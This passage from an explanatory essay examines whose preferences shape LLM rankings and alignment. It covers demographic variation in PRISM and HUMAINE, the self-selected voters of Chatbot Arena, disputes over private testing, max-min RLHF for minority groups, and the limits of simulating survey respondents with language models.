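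The rankings of models depended on who was rating. One model fell seven places among participants in Asia, and another rose seven in Africa. Some of this variation is chance, because even random samples of 100 participants produced quite different rankings. The researchers also applied their ranking method to votes from Chatbot Arena, the best-known public leaderboard, and found that OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM than in Chatbot Arena. The comparison doesn't show how much of this gap is due to who was rating, because PRISM's participants also talked about more controversial subjects and saw answers of 50 words or fewer.

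*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) reports a similar but larger project, HUMAINE, in which 23,404 people in the UK and US each talked to two anonymous models at once for at least three turns and then compared them. The statistical model estimates an overall skill for each language model, plus an adjustment for each age, ethnic and political group. It then poststratifies the leaderboard by averaging these adjustments, weighted by each group's share of the census.

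Models' ranks varied more with raters' age than with their politics or ethnicity. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. A model from the French company Mistral came first among Americans aged 18 to 34, but fifth among those aged 55 and over, and tenth among people of that age in the UK. Many of the 28 models were too close to separate statistically, so chance alone would move some of them by a place or two. But the groups supplied similar numbers of comparisons, so chance is unlikely to explain why ranks shifted about twice as much with age as with ethnicity.

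All three researchers work for Prolific, which sells access to the kind of participants they recommend. Their adjustment also leaves out education and can't correct for whatever makes someone join Prolific. PRISM has the same self-selection problem, as do the YouGov samples, which come from an opt-in panel. These studies replace unknown volunteers with a group whose demographic mix is right, but the people in it still volunteered.

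*PLURAL* (2026) extrapolates much further from a small sample. It starts from the survey answers of 2,000 people, 100 in each of 20 countries, matched on sex, age and education. Language models then turn each person's answers into invented prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected reply, all in English. A sample of 100 people can reproduce a country's mix of ages and still have a margin of error of 10 percentage points on a question that divides the country evenly. The choice of preferred reply also depends on language models' predictions of what a person with those answers would like.

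*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) had 550 raters choose between two courses of action in everyday situations, with ten people judging each situation. Every demographic group was about equally inclined to choose actions that showed a given trait. Groups with the same average could still disagree about particular situations, and the researchers recommend a larger and more geographically varied sample. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a skewed set of raters always gives a skewed answer.

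### Leaderboards as opt-in polls

Anyone can vote on Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena and, in January 2026, Arena). A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models chosen by the platform, and votes for one, for a tie or for "both are bad". The site reveals the names only after the vote, so a model's reputation can't sway the voter, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out. The platform combines the votes using the Bradley–Terry formula. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) objects that this gives each model a single quality score, as if the chance of one model beating another were the same for every voter.

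Arena doesn't invite its voters, so it has no response rate. In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (2025), the programmer Simon Willison describes them as a large community of model enthusiasts. The published votes include no information about who cast them, according to *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026), and one person may have voted many times. Analysts therefore can't weight the voters by age or education, which they can do with even a poor opt-in survey.

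The topics and languages of the prompts give some idea of who votes. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) sorted 135,634 votes from April to July 2025 by topic and found that about 30% of the prompts concerned programming or AI. HUMAINE's participants, who were also free to choose their subject, asked for technical assistance in only 2.4% of conversations and most often discussed health. The studies' categories differ, but not enough to explain this gap. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) reports that the four most common languages in the same three months of votes were English, Polish, Russian and Chinese. Spanish, Hindi and Arabic were not among them, though each has far more speakers than Polish.

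Jung and colleagues found that models' rankings changed from topic to topic, and built a tool that lets people choose how much each topic counts. This is importance weighting applied to prompts. Someone choosing a model for a cooking website can give recipes most of the weight, but must assume that Arena's voters judge recipes as the website's readers would. Over 1,000 prompts contained only a greeting, yet voters picked a winner 79% of the time. Arbitrary votes like these pull every model's win rate towards 50%, though they make up less than 1% of the data.

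*Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) makes the strongest claim against a single ranking. It ranked the models separately for each of 115 active Arena users and found that these rankings had an average correlation of 0.043 with the overall one, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. This probably understates how much typical users agree with everyone else, because a ranking based on one person's votes is very noisy and noise pushes correlations towards zero. The figure also depends heavily on the method, since the same users' rankings correlated better with the overall one under Elo, a scoring system from chess. Splitting each user's votes in half and comparing the two rankings would show how much of the disagreement is noise.

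Votes are at least not random. In *Search Arena* (2025), a related platform for models that search the web, three experts judged 100 of the comparisons and, excluding ties, agreed with the user's vote 68% of the time, against 50% by chance. The evidence makes it likely that Arena's ranking would change if a wider public voted, especially an older one. It doesn't show by how much, because PRISM and HUMAINE differ from Arena in prompts and answer lengths as well as voters.

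LMArena tells visitors that more votes make the leaderboard more "reliable and representative". As with any opt-in poll, more votes shrink the margins of error but don't by themselves make the voters more representative. The company also says it designed its anonymous battles and rotating users to reduce bias and reflect diverse uses, but the users who rotate in are still enthusiasts. The French government, which runs a similar site, is more cautious. *compar:IA* (2026) acknowledges that self-selection, the user population and the mix of prompts influence its votes, and calls the ranking indicative rather than definitive.

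### Faults that representative voters wouldn't fix

Most public criticism of Arena has been about problems other than self-selected voters. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), which draws on two million battles, argues that a few large companies could test many private versions of a model and publish only the best score. It found one company with 27 private variants. Picking the highest of 27 noisy scores overstates a model's quality even if the voters are a random sample of the public.

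LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and was open to every developer. It estimates that 50 private tests raise a score by about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that this gain shrinks to nothing as new votes arrive. It says the paper's figure of over 100 points came from a simulation with an arbitrary spread. On Arena's scale, a lead of 11 points means winning 52% of battles and a lead of 100 means winning 64%, so the dispute is about whether the effect matters. The company agreed to mark some scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. New votes correct scores that were high by luck, but they come from the same group of voters, and the reply doesn't discuss who votes.

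Close rankings are also fragile. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) shows that removing a tiny share of the votes can change which model ranks first, and cites work in which a few hundred rigged votes out of 1.7 million changed the top places. The length and formatting of responses can also sway voters, which *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) examines using 137,293 French votes. A representative sample of the public might well prefer neat formatting too.

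### Better raters, better candidates and the worst-off group

The simplest remedy is to choose or weight the raters. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) uses sortition, the method of picking citizens' assemblies by lottery subject to quotas, to draw a representative panel from PRISM's raters. It then compares models tuned on that panel's ratings with models tuned on all the raters' ratings. The lottery can pick only people who had joined Prolific and taken part in PRISM, so overlap fails for everyone else because they have no chance of being selected.

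Raters can also choose only between the answers they are shown. Zhang and colleagues found that when a model wrote four answers to the same everyday prompt, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time. A rater who held those values would usually have had no way to record a preference for them. Asking the model to write four answers "that represent diverse values" raised the figure to 60%. The researchers then tuned models towards each set of values on both kinds of answers, with another language model choosing the preferred ones. Models tuned on the usual answers did little better than chance against the originals, while those tuned on the varied answers won about 70% to 90% of comparisons. Even a perfectly representative panel would therefore have achieved little by rating the usual answers. The team later collected 233,319 comparisons of varied answers from 3,603 paid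 annotators in the same five countries. Of these annotators, 2,215 form subsets balanced on age, gender and ethnicity.

Another approach applies distributionally robust training to groups of raters. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) proves that one reward model can't serve groups whose preferences conflict, and instead learns a reward r_g for each group g. It then looks for the language model π whose answers y give the least satisfied group the highest average reward:

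$$\max_\pi\ \min_g\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_g(y)\big]$$

*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) does something similar without a separate reward model.

In the example with developers, this means the result no longer depends on how many of the raters are developers. But it does depend on the level of each group's scores, and choices between answers show only the gap between two scores. Ignoring the penalty, the max-min solution is to give each answer half the time if each group's two scores average zero, but to give A 38% of the time if each group's less-liked answer scores zero. The votes are identical in both cases, so how one group's dissatisfaction compares with another's depends on an arbitrary choice of zero point.

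The groups that need protecting also have the least data. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) acknowledges that max-min training has made results fairer between groups, and examines whether it still does when there is little data from the minority. Its method first learns features shared by all groups, so that data from a few minority raters are needed only to learn how their group differs. Multilevel regression uses the same idea when it pulls estimates for small states towards the overall prediction, and both methods fail when the minority differs in something the majority's data don't contain. None of these methods helps a group that nobody has labelled or recruited.

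### Whose preferences should count

If the company in the worked example had a perfectly representative set of raters, its model would give the plain-language answer 98% of the time. Most users prefer that answer, but the 80% of developers who prefer the other one would almost never get it. Representative sampling weights each group by its size, but a method that optimizes for the average preference can still override every minority.

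In PRISM, Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew small panels from their US sample, let each panel pick its favourite model, and measured how much other people liked it. Representative panels of 100 people usually chose better for the whole population than smaller panels or panels of 100 men. Panels of 100 white people, however, appeared to choose better than representative panels on average across the whole population, but their choices left non-white people worse off. Even the most popular model was people's first choice only 45% of the time when it appeared beside three others.

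A company could respond by offering different models to different people, protecting the worst-off group, or following the majority on style but not on safety. No sample can show which of these is best. Santurkar's team also doubt that a model should always match the population's opinions, since it would then reproduce the population's prejudices. The choice of target population is also open to dispute. A company might reasonably count only its current users, but they too have selected themselves, and people who avoid the product because it doesn't suit them would have no influence on it.

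### Language models as substitutes for respondents

A language model could perhaps answer surveys for people who won't. In silicon sampling, which Argyle and colleagues introduced in 2023, a researcher describes a person's age, sex, party and other traits to a model and asks it to answer as that person would. According to *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026), the simulated answers in the original study matched both the distribution of human answers and the correlations between questions. In principle, a researcher could simulate one person for every combination of traits in the census, including the types of people who never reply.

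Simulating survey answers with a language model is poststratification with the model supplying the predictions, so its accuracy depends on whether those predictions are right for people who don't respond. There is good reason to doubt that they are, because the model learned from people who wrote things online, and feedback from raters then shaped its answers. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) cites evidence that models' opinions cluster around those of younger, liberal people in Western countries, and that simulated answers vary less than real ones. In Santurkar's tests, describing a group to the model helped only modestly and did not eliminate any of the differences in how well it matched various groups.

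The errors tend to be larger for groups with less influence on the training data. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) describes an earlier test in Singapore in which simulated answers were more accurate for people who were young, male, Chinese and Christian, and much less accurate for Malay respondents aged 35 to 44. Accuracy also varies by subject. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) reports that when models were given the demographic mix of a US election study, their answers agreed well with the study's on neutral questions but less well on race and gender equality. Simulated people lean towards the socially acceptable answer, so they may be least reliable on the questions where people who distrust pollsters differ most from people who don't.

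A model learns how traits and answers go together, so its training data needs more than accurate overall percentages. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) tests this by measuring how well a set of simulated respondents covers the real ones. In the main tests, every language model did worse than a crude baseline that drew each answer separately from the overall percentages, ignoring any link between a person's answers. A conventional statistical model that preserved the correlations between questions beat all the language models at every sample size. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) draws a similar distinction between matching a population's totals and simulating its members.

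Simulations of people are more accurate when they use more detailed information about those people. Simulations based on two-hour interviews reproduced people's answers to a national survey 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers when asked again. But people who won't fill in a questionnaire are unlikely to agree to a two-hour interview, so this method adds detail only about those already willing to take part.

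Simulated answers can still supplement real ones by serving as the predictions in the prediction-powered formula from the last section, as long as the real answers come from a random sample.
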